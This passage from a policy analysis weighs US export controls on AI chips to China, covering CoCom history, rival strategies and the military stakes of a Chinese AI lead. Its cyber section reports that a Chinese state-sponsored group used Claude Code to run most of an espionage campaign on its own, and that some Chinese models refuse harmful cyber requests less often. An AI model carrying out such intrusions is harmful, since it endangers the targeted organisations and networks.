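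Mountain's estimate of a two-to-five-year lead is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's much longer estimate for about the same time. A lead in laboratory samples can differ by years from a lead in factory output or in weapons already in service, which may explain part of the discrepancy. Both estimates came from officials whose department wanted strict controls.

Soviet behaviour is better evidence that the embargo had some effect. The Department of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) describes a state programme that set aside about half a billion roubles a year, then worth some $1.4 billion, to obtain Western documents and single pieces of equipment. In the early 1980s, officials issued more than 3,500 requests a year, and collectors satisfied about a third of them. A government does not usually spend that much to steal what it can easily buy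 or make. But the embargo also leaked badly, since more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from what the programme obtained.

Nobody can measure how far behind the Soviet Union would have been without CoCom. The Pentagon's own paper attributed Soviet dependence on Western innovation to poor incentives, rigid bureaucracy, secrecy and isolation. Factory managers had quotas to meet and lost output if they stopped to introduce something new. Hanson found that the managers of one chemical plant made their British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Relying on stolen designs also had a drawback. The CIA's *Dependence of Soviet Military Power on Economic Relations With the West* (1981) warned that copying whole systems, such as computers, locked the Soviets into a permanent lag, because the West had moved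 on to a new design by the time they had reproduced the old one.

Every estimate of the technology gap combines the effects of the embargo with those of the Soviet economy's own failings, and there is no Soviet Union with free access to Western technology to compare against. Marks (2023), in *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War*, credits export controls with a "critical role" in the West's success, which is more than this evidence can support. Lind and Mastanduno's view that the Soviet economy did more than CoCom to hold the country back is more plausible, but it also goes beyond the evidence. The two causes probably reinforced each other, because an economy that innovates badly suffers most when it loses access to foreign innovations. If so, the same embargo would do less harm to China, which is much better than the Soviet Union was at developing the technology it obtains.

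In their 1981 estimate, CIA analysts thought that wider controls and fewer leaks could slow the improvement of Soviet weapons by the late 1980s or early 1990s. They also thought the United States would achieve little by acting alone.

### Longer lists, leaks and quarrels with allies

Lind and Mastanduno use this history to argue that the chip controls will disappoint their supporters. They expect that the list of controlled goods will keep growing, that restricted goods will reach China anyway, and that the effort will damage American alliances.

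CoCom's list grew partly because almost any advanced technology has some military use, and partly because politicians feared blame. Western machinery that had seemed harmless became a scandal when Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in trucks from a factory equipped with it. In the 1980s the Pentagon insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop. Because decisions had to be unanimous, one government could also keep an obsolete item on the list. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System* argued in 1987 that keeping such items on the list damaged enforcement, because governments paid lip service to controls they no longer believed in.

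The chip rules followed this pattern until January 2025, with each revision broader than the last. Lind and Mastanduno thought the list would probably grow further under Trump, but his administration mostly relaxed the controls until November 2026. It restricted Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip designed for China, in April 2025, but allowed its sale again by August, reportedly in return for Chinese concessions on critical minerals. CoCom also had periods of relaxation, and during the détente of the 1970s its members requested thousands of exceptions a year. Both records suggest that controls widen when Washington is alarmed and loosen when it wants a bargain, rather than growing steadily. Companies and allies cannot plan around these changes, and a rival can wait for Washington to loosen the controls again.

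The prediction about leaks has held up better. Chinese buyers have used shell companies and resellers much as Soviet buyers did, and China's main nuclear weapons laboratory obtained Intel and Nvidia chips despite an American ban. China makes far better use of what it gets than the Soviet Union did, as SMIC's work with older lithography machines shows. Lind and Mastanduno also suggest that scarcity may be speeding up Chinese innovation, citing the efficient R1 model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. This is less convincing. A shortage of chips gives engineers a reason to write more economical software, but DeepSeek might have done no worse with more chips.

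The worst quarrel among the allies concerned a gas pipeline from Siberia to Western Europe. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies supplying equipment for the pipeline. Margaret Thatcher, otherwise a close ally of Reagan, said Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend", and European governments told their companies to honour the contracts. The allies quarrelled even though trade with the Warsaw Pact was never more than a tenth of their total. They have far more trade to lose with China, and China's military threat to Europe is more remote than the Soviet one was.

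No institution like CoCom exists to settle such disputes. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has forty-two members and a common control list, but it names no target country and lets each member make its own export decisions. Russia is a member and has obstructed updates to the list. The list includes extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, but nothing in the arrangement obliges the Netherlands to keep them from China. Washington has therefore negotiated with one government at a time, and Chinese firms have stockpiled equipment between American announcements and allied ones. Lind and Mastanduno nevertheless advise against founding another CoCom, because a new one would force governments such as South Korea's to choose sides openly.

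### Why chips might be easier to deny

Supporters of the chip controls can answer that AI chips are unlike most of what CoCom tried to restrict. The Soviets could buy milling machines in at least half a dozen countries, and Toshiba defended its sales by saying that the French were already selling them. When one firm controls a chokepoint, as ASML does with its lithography machines, no competitor can make the sale if that firm refuses.

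Quantity also matters, because four machines were enough to equip a shipyard, but a company training a leading model needs at least tens of thousands of chips. Lind and Mastanduno cite a July 2025 report that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had been smuggled into China. At $30,000 or more apiece, that is at most about 33,000 chips, less than 4 per cent of the number that BIS had approved for sale to companies with Chinese ties by May 2026. This comparison suggests that a change in licensing policy can matter far more than a large smuggling operation.

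Smuggled chips also fall behind within a few years, so the buyer has to keep smuggling, whereas a milling machine can cut propellers for decades. Under Bucy's distinction between products and know-how, a chip is a product, and owning one brings a country little closer to making one. Controls on chips could therefore have an effect within a few years, sooner than the CIA expected from controls on weapons technology in 1981.

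This is a good argument about physical chips in bulk. It does not apply to chips that a Chinese company rents in another country, or to algorithms and model parameters, which anyone who has them can copy at almost no cost. It also does not apply to military projects that need only a few thousand chips, which smugglers can supply. The Soviet Union remained dangerous for decades with technology years out of date, and China's armed forces may not need the best models to benefit from AI.

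The concentration of chipmaking may not last either. Lind and Mastanduno argue that controls on chokepoints work best at first, before the target adapts, and China is spending heavily on its own lithography machines. If it succeeds, smuggling will matter much less, because Chinese factories could supply the chips in bulk.

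## The strategies on offer and what each must assume

Proposals for dealing with China in AI range from cutting off its access to every AI input to agreeing on limits that would bind both countries. Most include export controls. The proposals differ in how much they would withhold and in what must be true of AI, China and the American government for them to work.

### Denying the whole supply chain

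Michael Hochberg, whose long telegram called for sudden export bans, has since applied the idea to AI with Michaela Dodge of the National Institute for Public Policy. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg 2026) calls for strict controls toward China, Russia, Iran and North Korea on "the entire stack", meaning everything that goes into an AI system. The controls would cover hardware, cloud access, intellectual property, software, the movement of skilled people and "the chips already in the wild". The United States would act on its own authority and press its allies to follow.

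The article cites estimates that the West's chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years, and argues that good policy could achieve the longer figure. It does not explain what halves in that time. The works it cites date from 2022 to 2024, so a five-year half-life could end as early as 2027. The article also discloses that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the part containing the estimate and the list, and that the human authors then edited it. The figure is a rough guess, and a strategy that depends on it needs a better source.

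Oren Cass, who runs the think tank American Compass, reaches a similar position for economic reasons. In a set of reactions that Brookings published, he argued that limiting military technology was not enough and that "decoupling is essential". Decoupling means cutting trade, investment and research ties between two economies. Cass complained that the Biden administration still trusted markets to produce good results with China after it had stopped trusting them at home.

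### A small yard, or a selective break

The Biden administration described its policy as much narrower. On 16 September 2022, three weeks before the first general chip controls, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the "sliding scale", under which Washington had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead of its rivals. He said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced logic and memory chips. Buchanan, who served in that administration, recalls in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he and others arrived convinced of the importance of computing power and had the controls in place before ChatGPT came out.

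The following April, Sullivan (2023) gave the policy its slogan, "a small yard and high fence", in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Renewing American Economic Leadership*. The slogan meant that the government would tightly restrict a few sensitive technologies and leave other trade alone. He said the controls would cover technology that "could tilt the military balance", and he rejected Beijing's description of them as a "technology blockade".

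Keeping the yard small is hard when AI has so many uses. Sullivan (2026), in *The Tech High Ground*, argues that a lead in AI would speed up progress in virtually every field of science and military power. If so, even a short list of controlled goods would protect a very broad advantage. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* recommends a narrower and clearer yard, with a standing process for technical advice and regular updates to the thresholds.

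Michael McFaul, a political scientist and former US ambassador to Russia, recommends "selective decoupling" across the whole economic relationship. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026), an excerpt from his book, was published on 18 November 2026, as Trump travelled to China. McFaul would end some ties completely, including sales of the most sophisticated AI chips, research that helps China's armed forces and the admission of Chinese military and intelligence officers to American universities. He would keep or expand trade where it benefits Americans. He expects full decoupling to cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade, and he doubts it is possible, since the democracies failed to isolate the much smaller Russian economy after 2022.

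McFaul also sees a benefit in China's dependence on foreign trade, because it gives Chinese leaders more to lose by invading Taiwan. Hochberg sees the same dependence as a weakness to exploit. The United States cannot exploit this dependence for long and still rely on it to deter an invasion, because it cannot threaten to cut trade ties it has already cut.

Many people in Washington accept some version of the middle way, but it leaves the difficult decisions open. In the foreword to Jon Bateman's *U.S.-China Technological “Decoupling”*, Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, asked whether a "partial" separation meant cutting 15 per cent of technological ties or 85 per cent, and found little agreement. McFaul's rule clearly forbids selling China the newest Nvidia chip, but it also leaves open whether to sell the older H200.

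### Spreading American AI abroad

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave more weight to exports. Executive Order 14320 set up an export programme, and the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) invited groups of companies to put together "full-stack" packages of chips, data storage, models, security and applications. Officials promote the packages they select, and the chosen groups may also get faster reviews of their export licences, according to the law firm Simpson Thacher's memo *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026). The memo adds that the programme excludes Chinese companies and technologies. An under secretary quoted by the U.S. Department of Commerce said the aim is for the next generation of AI infrastructure to use "American technology, standards,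 and values".

The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications to the AI exports programme by July. In November the government chose 33 consortia led by 19 companies, including Microsoft and IBM, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026). These companies already sell worldwide, so the number of consortia is not evidence of new sales. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) had warned in June against using the programme to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway, and wanted the government to treat it as a tool of foreign policy.

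The United States can sell AI chips to the rest of the world while denying them to China, as long as the exported chips do not end up serving Chinese customers. In the same week that it promoted the consortia, the government tightened the rules on chip sales to foreign data centres (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Nvidia's case for selling to China is incompatible with denial, because no government can keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips while denying them the same chips.

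### Bargaining with chips, and limits on both sides

Sam Winter-Levy compared three approaches to AI exports for the Carnegie Endowment in late 2024, after interviews with companies and officials in several countries. He focused mainly on buyers such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Supporters of "control" would share the best technology only with close allies, while supporters of "diffusion" would sell it widely before China does. Most accounts of China policy omit his third approach, "leverage", in which Washington would trade access to chips for concessions such as security measures at the data centre, a break with Huawei or help with an unrelated peace deal.

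To use chips as leverage, Washington must judge accurately what they are worth to the buyer. It gives away a strategic asset if it asks for too little, and the buyer may turn to China if it asks for too much. Bargaining also takes time, and Microsoft complained about how long it waited for licences for a project in the Emirates. The Trump administration reportedly bargained with China too, in a deal over the H20. That is difficult to reconcile with denial, since a government that believes China must not have a chip should not be willing to trade it.

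A more ambitious bargain would limit AI development in both countries. Sullivan's *The Tech High Ground* points to a small precedent from 2024, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government, consider a "mutual restraint agreement" in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026), under which both sides would hold back while their safety measures caught up. They think such a deal would be fragile because neither side trusts the other, compliance is hard to check, and the side that cheated might gain a great deal.

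Dodge and Hochberg reject an AI treaty with China outright. They argue that American courts would enforce it while the Chinese Communist Party ignored it, and that any slowdown helps whichever country is behind. They add that inspectors cannot count AI as they count missiles, because the same model can draft both a legal brief and a phishing campaign.

Their point about models is sound, but they say much the same about computing power, which fits badly with their own proposal. To control "the chips already in the wild", a government would need to know where large numbers of them are, and that knowledge would also help to check a limit on the largest data centres. The same knowledge would not be enough for a treaty, which would also have to cover chips made in China and would probably require inspectors there.

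### What controls leave out

"Comprehensive" can mean that the United States denies China every input to AI, as Dodge and Hochberg propose, or that it coordinates everything that affects the competition, including what it does at home. The second meaning adds more, because export controls can slow China down but do not build American chip factories or train engineers.

The most dramatic proposal for speeding up the American side is a "Manhattan Project" for AI, named after the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the comparison in a widely read June 2024 memo. He expected breakthroughs within a few years that could change the balance of power. The Carnegie Endowment article quotes him objecting to leaving the necessary data centres in the hands of "some capricious Middle Eastern dictatorship". In November 2024 the US-China Economic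 and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a government-funded programme on the same model to develop artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work).

Sullivan and Feldman explain what a Manhattan Project for AI might involve. The government would mobilise public resources, impose military levels of secrecy and perhaps use the Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president wide powers over industry. It would also have to choose between one central project, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which may find answers faster. This strategy is separate from denial, since the United States could speed up its own work without restricting China's, or do the reverse.

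Sullivan's plan in *The Tech High Ground* is less dramatic but broader. He wants the government to support manufacturing as well as research, building on the $52 billion that Congress provided for chipmaking in 2022. He would make it easier for foreign scientists and engineers to come and stay, and shorten a permit process that can delay construction by a decade. He wants the armed forces to adopt AI and cheap drones faster, because new technology can't deter a war if nobody uses it. He also wants allies to coordinate their industrial policies, which matters because several of the chokepoints are in allied countries. He blames the Trump administration for damaging those alliances, though he is not a neutral judge.

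Permits for power stations affect whether export controls work, although different officials handle them. American AI companies have looked to the Gulf partly because they need energy, land and capital. If they cannot get enough electricity at home, they will press for permission to build abroad, where it is harder to keep chips and models from China.

Much of the domestic programme is uncontroversial among specialists. Bateman (2022), in *Key Takeaways from “U.S.-China Technological ‘Decoupling’”*, had already recommended bold investment at home and narrow restrictions on China. Winter-Levy found that nearly all the analysts and companies in his three camps supported skilled immigration, research funding and faster permits, though politicians did not necessarily agree. But a plan this broad can fail to set priorities. Sullivan boasts that every party and faction will find its goals in his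 plan, which makes it easier to win support for but gives a president little help in choosing among those goals.

### The danger of planning around one guess

A single grand plan can commit the government to one forecast about AI. Sullivan and Feldman try to avoid this by asking whether AI progress will continue to superintelligence or level off for a long time, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to make them first or plans to imitate them and sell cheap versions. With two possible answers to each of the three questions, there are eight possible worlds, and the best policy differs among them.

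If superintelligence is coming and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, they would tighten export controls as far as the government can enforce them and consider a Manhattan Project. If progress levels off and copying is easy, they would put more effort into spreading American systems, which they think export controls might hinder. If China builds a workable alternative to American chips, chip controls become "essentially useless" in any case. They advise officials to choose the scenario that seems most likely, prepare plans for the others and prefer reversible policies.

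Other critics think the government has already made its guess. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (QOSHE, 2026) that the Action Plan wrongly treats the competition as a race with one finish line and one winner. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, similarly objects to combining "maximum acceleration" with "maximum denial".

The eight worlds help to show why people disagree, but not which world is likely. Reversibility is also an uncertain guide. It favours denial when officials are unsure, because BIS can lift a ban in months but cannot recall a chip after delivery. But a Chinese customer who has moved to Huawei may never come back, and China will not dismantle a chip industry that it built because of the ban.

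### The case for denial in seven premises

The argument for denying China advanced AI chips and the means to make them depends on these claims:

1. A Chinese lead in AI would be militarily dangerous to the United States and its allies.
2. A Chinese lead would be economically costly to them.
3. Chips limit progress in AI, and the United States and its allies control the supply.
4. Governments can enforce the controls well enough to keep most of the restricted computing power from China.
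5. The resulting delay lasts long enough to matter.
6. The costs, such as lost sales, retaliation and quarrels with allies, are smaller than the gain.
7. Denial does not raise the risk of war or accident by more than it lowers it.

A supporter of denial could give up either the military or the economic danger as a reason for acting and rely on the other, but the claims about chips, enforcement and delay must all be true. If each claim had an 80 per cent chance of being true, and the three were independent, the chance that all were true would be about 51 per cent.

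| Strategy | Premises it needs | Premises it can do without | What else it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of the whole supply chain | 1 or 2, and all of 3 to 7 | Either 1 or 2 | Governments can also police cloud access, software and the movement of talent |
| Small yard, high fence | 1 and 3 to 7, for a few technologies | 2 | Officials can separate sensitive technology from the rest |
| Selective decoupling | 1 and 3 to 7, for its chip controls | 2; its measures outside AI do not need 3 to 5 | Trade makes China less willing to start a war |
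| Spreading American AI outside China | 2, and enough of 4 to prevent diversion | 1, 3, 5, 6 and 7 | Early customers stay with their first supplier |
| Bargaining with access to chips | 3 | 5 | Buyers want the chips more than they mind the conditions |
| Negotiated limits | None | All seven | Both sides prefer limits to a race and can check compliance |
| Manhattan Project for AI | 1 or 2, in a strong form | 3 to 7, unless combined with denial | The first country to succeed gains a lead that others cannot quickly copy |

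Some of the premises also work against each other. Stricter enforcement gives China a stronger reason to replace American chips, which could shorten the delay. Sullivan replies that Chinese leaders had made a domestic chip industry a top priority before the controls existed. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, because Chinese companies had less reason to buy Chinese chips while they could still buy from Nvidia.

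How long a delay must last depends on the forecast for AI. A year might be enough if the first country to build self-improving systems gains a permanent lead. Scholars such as Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Winter-Levy cites, expect AI's military and economic effects to arrive over decades as people learn to use it, more as electricity's did. In that case, even a ten-year delay in obtaining the best chips might matter less than how quickly each country adopts ordinary AI.

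## The defence stakes of a Chinese lead in AI

The case for denial begins with the premise that a Chinese lead in AI would endanger the United States and its allies militarily. Supporters hold this premise in a weaker and a stronger form. The weaker form, which hardly anyone disputes, is that AI makes armed forces more effective, so better AI would make China's more dangerous. That would justify some expense to slow China down. The stronger form is that the country with the best models, even if it leads by only a few months, can gain a military advantage that its rival cannot undo. If that is true, almost any expense to slow China down would be justified.

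Official statements do not settle which claim is right. ODNI (2026), the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, wrote in its March threat assessment that leadership in AI gives the United States a "first-mover advantage" and that China aims to take the lead by 2030. It did not estimate how large the advantage is or how long it lasts. In *Winning the Defining Contest*, Williams (2025) thinks the competition could "upset the balance of power", but also expects it to last for decades, while AI becomes as ordinary as electricity. If that forecast is right, a lead of a few months would matter little.

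### Which tasks need the best model

AI already helps armed forces choose targets and make decisions faster, and ODNI expects it to contribute to weapons design, cyber operations and drones that need less human control. Most of these tasks do not require the world's most capable model.

| Military task | What AI contributes | Is a good model enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analysis | Translates, searches and summarises messages, images and public sources | Usually; access to data matters more |
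| Targeting | Recognises ships, vehicles and buildings, and ranks them as targets | Usually |
| Drones | Steers and recognises objects when jamming cuts the radio link | Yes; the best models are too large to carry |
| Command | Forecasts events, drafts plans and coordinates units | Partly; better models plan better, but officers must trust them |
| Weapons design | Runs simulations, writes code and proposes designs | For now; not if models begin to do the research themselves |
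| Cyber operations | Finds software flaws and uses them to break in | Often not, against a well-defended target |

Analysts can wait a minute for an answer and check it, so a model somewhat worse than the best is still useful to them. In the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) compared models on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The leading Chinese models solved about 50 per cent, against more than 55 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. Remler judged the Chinese models good enough for selective use in intelligence analysis and planning, and newer models have since overtaken all of those tested. Early in the 2026 war with Iran, Claude models reportedly helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If Chinese models trail by some months, China now has models about as good as the ones the Americans used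 then.

A small drone cannot power the hardware for a frontier model, and jamming can cut it off from a data centre. Chinese military researchers have therefore turned to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The distilled model keeps only some of the stronger model's abilities, but a drone needs only a few. In July 2026, MyJoyOnline carried a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. In one 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology shrank an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse live video and help choose targets without a radio link. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences ran a similar target-recognition model in simulated operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

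Remler argues that Washington should measure Chinese AI by what it can do, regardless of how it compares with American models. This is right for tasks such as recognising a destroyer in a photograph, where a reliable model gains little from further improvement. It is less helpful when the opponent also uses AI, because the capability needed then rises as the opponent's model improves.

### What the People's Liberation Army is buying

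The best public evidence about China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), comes from its procurement notices. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), by three researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), analysed more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from 2023 and 2024. The requests cover every domain of war, and many are for ways to detect American ships and submarines or counter American satellites. One is for a system that can control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

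The PLA also wants software that helps officers make decisions, partly because it distrusts their judgement. It has not fought a major war since 1979, and Chinese writers call the resulting softness "peace disease". *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) examines whether the PLA is ready for battle.

These notices show what the PLA wanted, but not whether it received anything that worked. Most have small budgets and many set deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments and prototypes. None is for a major weapons system, and classified purchases are missing. Probasco and colleagues did not count requests by military task, so their work does not show how much of the PLA's effort goes into, for example, drones rather than translation. The documents are no longer online, and CSET does not cite them individually, so other researchers cannot easily check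 the findings.

Other studies show that the PLA is quickly adopting China's open-weight models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, published in October 2025, found dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months that called for tools built on DeepSeek's models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, describes several requests. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training ground for hackers, with functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". In August 2025, another unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison.

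The PLA uses foreign models too. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, judged it very likely that Chinese military intelligence work draws on models from Meta and OpenAI as well as DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to the Reuters review, researchers in PLA Unit 96941 wanted help with sensitive military code but could not send secrets to an outside model. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code, then used the summaries to train a Chinese model that could run inside military networks. GPT-3.5 was far from the best model by the time they published, which suggests the project did not need a frontier model.

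The Pentagon released the latest edition of its annual report on Chinese military power on 23 December 2025 (Erickson, 2025). The report is less specific about AI than the procurement studies are. According to DefenseScoop (2025), it describes continued Chinese investment during 2024 in unmanned systems, intelligence and surveillance. DeepSeek released its R1 model, which the PLA quickly adopted, after 2024 had ended.

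A passage in Small Wars Journal estimates that Chinese strikes could reach 1,500 to 2,000 nautical miles from China and seriously disrupt American forces in the region. To hit a moving ship at that distance, the PLA must find it and track it until the missile arrives. AI that picks ships out of satellite images and combines the results with radar and radio signals would make those missiles more dangerous. Such a system would depend mainly on satellites, sensors and a competent image model, so a six-month American lead in language models would offer little protection.

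### Why civilian chips are a military concern

Military-civil fusion is China's policy of removing barriers between civilian technology and the armed forces, which the leadership made a national priority in 2017. The PLA invites commercial companies to bid for its work, and state plans call for the civilian and military sectors to share research. The 2017 National Intelligence Law requires every organisation and citizen to "support, assist, and cooperate" with intelligence work. Remler concludes that practical obstacles slow the process, but no Chinese company has the legal or political freedom to refuse when the Party asks.

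Commercial firms have not displaced China's old defence industry. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* identified 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract in 2,857 AI-related award notices from 2023 and 2024. Among the 338 that won two or more, state-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties held eleven of the top fifteen places. Remler, citing CSET's data, reports that firms outside this group made up 70 per cent of the winners. Both findings can be true because a few established suppliers can win many contracts each while hundreds of newcomers win one or two.

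Export officials normally ask who is buying a chip and what for, but under military-civil fusion, a civilian buyer with a civilian purpose is less reassuring. Alibaba can buy chips for a civilian data centre, train a model on them and release it, and the PLA can then use the model without having bought the chips. The PLA could do this without fusion, because anyone can download an open-weight model, and it has already used American ones. Fusion matters more for access to what the PLA cannot download: engineers' help in adapting a model, time in a company's data centre, and models that the company has not released.

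The PLA also seeks American chips directly. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of requests for advanced US-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025 a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model how objects appear to radar and infrared sensors, which is useful for designing weapons and hiding them. A 2024 request was for ten million hours of supercomputer time from a supplier that could provide restricted Nvidia chips. These requests show that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was too sweeping when he argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many notices do insist on Chinese hardware, however, and an October 2025 Reuters report carried by Taipei Times (2025) found PLA affiliates seeking and using Huawei chips.

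The known quantities are small. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that traces illicit networks, examined contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026 and found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted American chips for about $1.7 million. It said that their academic status obscured ties to military and intelligence bodies. By May 2026, BIS had approved more than 15,000 times as many chips for companies with Chinese ties. No realistic control will stop a laboratory from obtaining sixteen chips. The controls are far more likely to affect the PLA by slowing the civilian companies that train its models, because those companies need tens of thousands of chips.

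### Cyber operations

Cyber operations are the strongest case for thinking that even a short lead in AI matters, because the attacker's tools are software and a new model can be put to use within days. ODNI already calls China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American government, business and infrastructure networks, and says that China continues to gain access to systems it might want to disrupt later.

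In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used the company's programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Dodge and Hochberg write that the model carried out 80 to 90 per cent of the campaign on its own, at times sending several requests a second, and that roughly four of the intrusions succeeded. This is a modest success rate for a skilled team, but skilled hackers are scarce, and a group that can automate most of the work can try many more targets with the same people.

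Supporters of denial often cite this campaign, although the attackers rented an American model and needed neither a Chinese lead nor exported chips. It does show why China's own models matter, because Anthropic could monitor its customers' activity and cut off the attackers, whereas nobody outside China can monitor or switch off a model running on a Chinese computer. Chinese developers also train their models less thoroughly to refuse harmful requests. Remler reports that DeepSeek-R1 refused harmful cyber requests less than half as often as GPT-4o or Claude Opus 4.5.

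Remler also compared scores on CyBench, a collection of hacking exercises from professional competitions. DeepSeek-R1, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking could handle common security tests but needed human guidance for multi-step attacks, while OpenAI's GPT-5 could complete some tasks suited to a mid-level human operator. Remler expected Chinese models to reach that level during 2026. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so they have probably done so by now, unless China is well over a year behind in cyber.

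American models have meanwhile begun finding software flaws in large numbers. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in every major operating system and browser. The oldest had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Anthropic first gave selected defenders access to the model so that they could fix flaws.

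A lead in finding software flaws matters a great deal because the country that has it can repair its own systems, or break into its rival's, before the rival knows the flaws exist. The effects can outlast the lead, since access gained in a few weeks can last for years and a country keeps the plans it steals. But defenders benefit only if they install the repairs. A Chinese group with a six-month-old model can still get into a water company that has not updated its software for a year. A country with more chips can also run more copies of its model and search more software at once.

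### If China trails by six months

Suppose that China's best model always matches the best American model of six months earlier. The AI each side can use in war also depends on how long its armed forces take to adopt a new model. If American forces take *A* years and Chinese forces take *C* years, American troops use AI that is *A* years old, while Chinese troops use the equivalent of American AI that is *C* + 0.5 years old. The American advantage in the field is therefore *C* + 0.5 − *A* years of progress.

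| American adoption time | Chinese adoption time | Advantage in the field |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | United States, by 6 months |
| 5 years | 5 years | United States, by 6 months, but with models from 2021 |
| 5 years | 3 years | China, by 18 months |
| 3 months | 5 years | United States, by more than 5 years |

Slow adoption on both sides makes the six-month lead much less useful, though it does not remove it. If both militaries took five years to adopt new models, they would now be using models from December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT. They would also lose surprise, since each side could study what a new model can do and prepare countermeasures years before meeting it in battle. If only the American military were that slow, China would field the better AI despite having worse laboratories.

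A lead in AI is most likely to give a lasting advantage where people can put new models to use quickly. Hackers can use a new model at once, and intelligence analysts can use it as soon as they have permission to give it secret data. A six-month lead matters less in weapons design, because new weapons take years to test and manufacture. For drones, how many each side can build and how fast its troops learn to use them will usually matter more than which country leads in AI.

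Five years is realistic for some purposes but much too long for others. Before American forces can use new software, officials must grant an "authority to operate", which confirms that it is secure. This can take years, and a Pentagon official quoted by Defense One (2025) called the process "a tremendous barrier". *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026) found that it was still holding up the delivery of America's most advanced technology to the troops who need it. Yet American forces used Claude in the war with Iran, and in December 2025 the Pentagon announced plans to make xAI's Grok models available to all its staff within months. ODNI notes that both sides in the war in Ukraine have developed new measures and countermeasures within weeks.

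The speed of the PLA's AI adoption is harder to judge. Its three-to-six-month deadlines suggest urgency, and its units were asking for DeepSeek tools within months of R1's release. But many requests exclude companies less than three years old, and a prototype on one unit's computers is far from a system that a whole navy trusts. If the PLA wants AI because it distrusts its officers, those officers may also use the AI badly.

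### Can a short lead be decisive?

The argument for a decisive advantage depends on the lead growing. In this account, AI that improves itself turns a six-month lead into the equivalent of many years. The leading country then applies its models to several military problems at once, such as disabling enemy command networks, locating missile submarines and designing weapons against which its rival has no defence. By the time the rival catches up in AI, it has lost the ability to resist. Bureaucratic delay only partly answers this argument, because sufficiently capable models could write the software, check its security and train the users themselves.

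Some steps would still take time. AI can design a missile interceptor in an afternoon, but a factory must build thousands of them, and only testing shows whether they work. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that opponents in war learn to be unpredictable. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses at random cannot expect to lose more often than they win, however brilliant the opponent. The argument shows that greater intelligence does not guarantee victory, although war offers more freedom than that game, and a more intelligent side might find moves that its enemy has not imagined.

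A lasting victory would also require the leader to act on its advantage. In Lawfare's analysis, the leader would have to conquer its rival, threaten it with annihilation, or destroy its capacity for AI research and monitor it for ever. Against a country with nuclear weapons, the leader would need to be almost certain that none of those weapons would survive to be used in retaliation. Apart from the danger of war this creates, the difficulty makes a decisive advantage from a few months' lead unlikely. Such an advantage would be more plausible if AI self-improvement widened the lead to many years.

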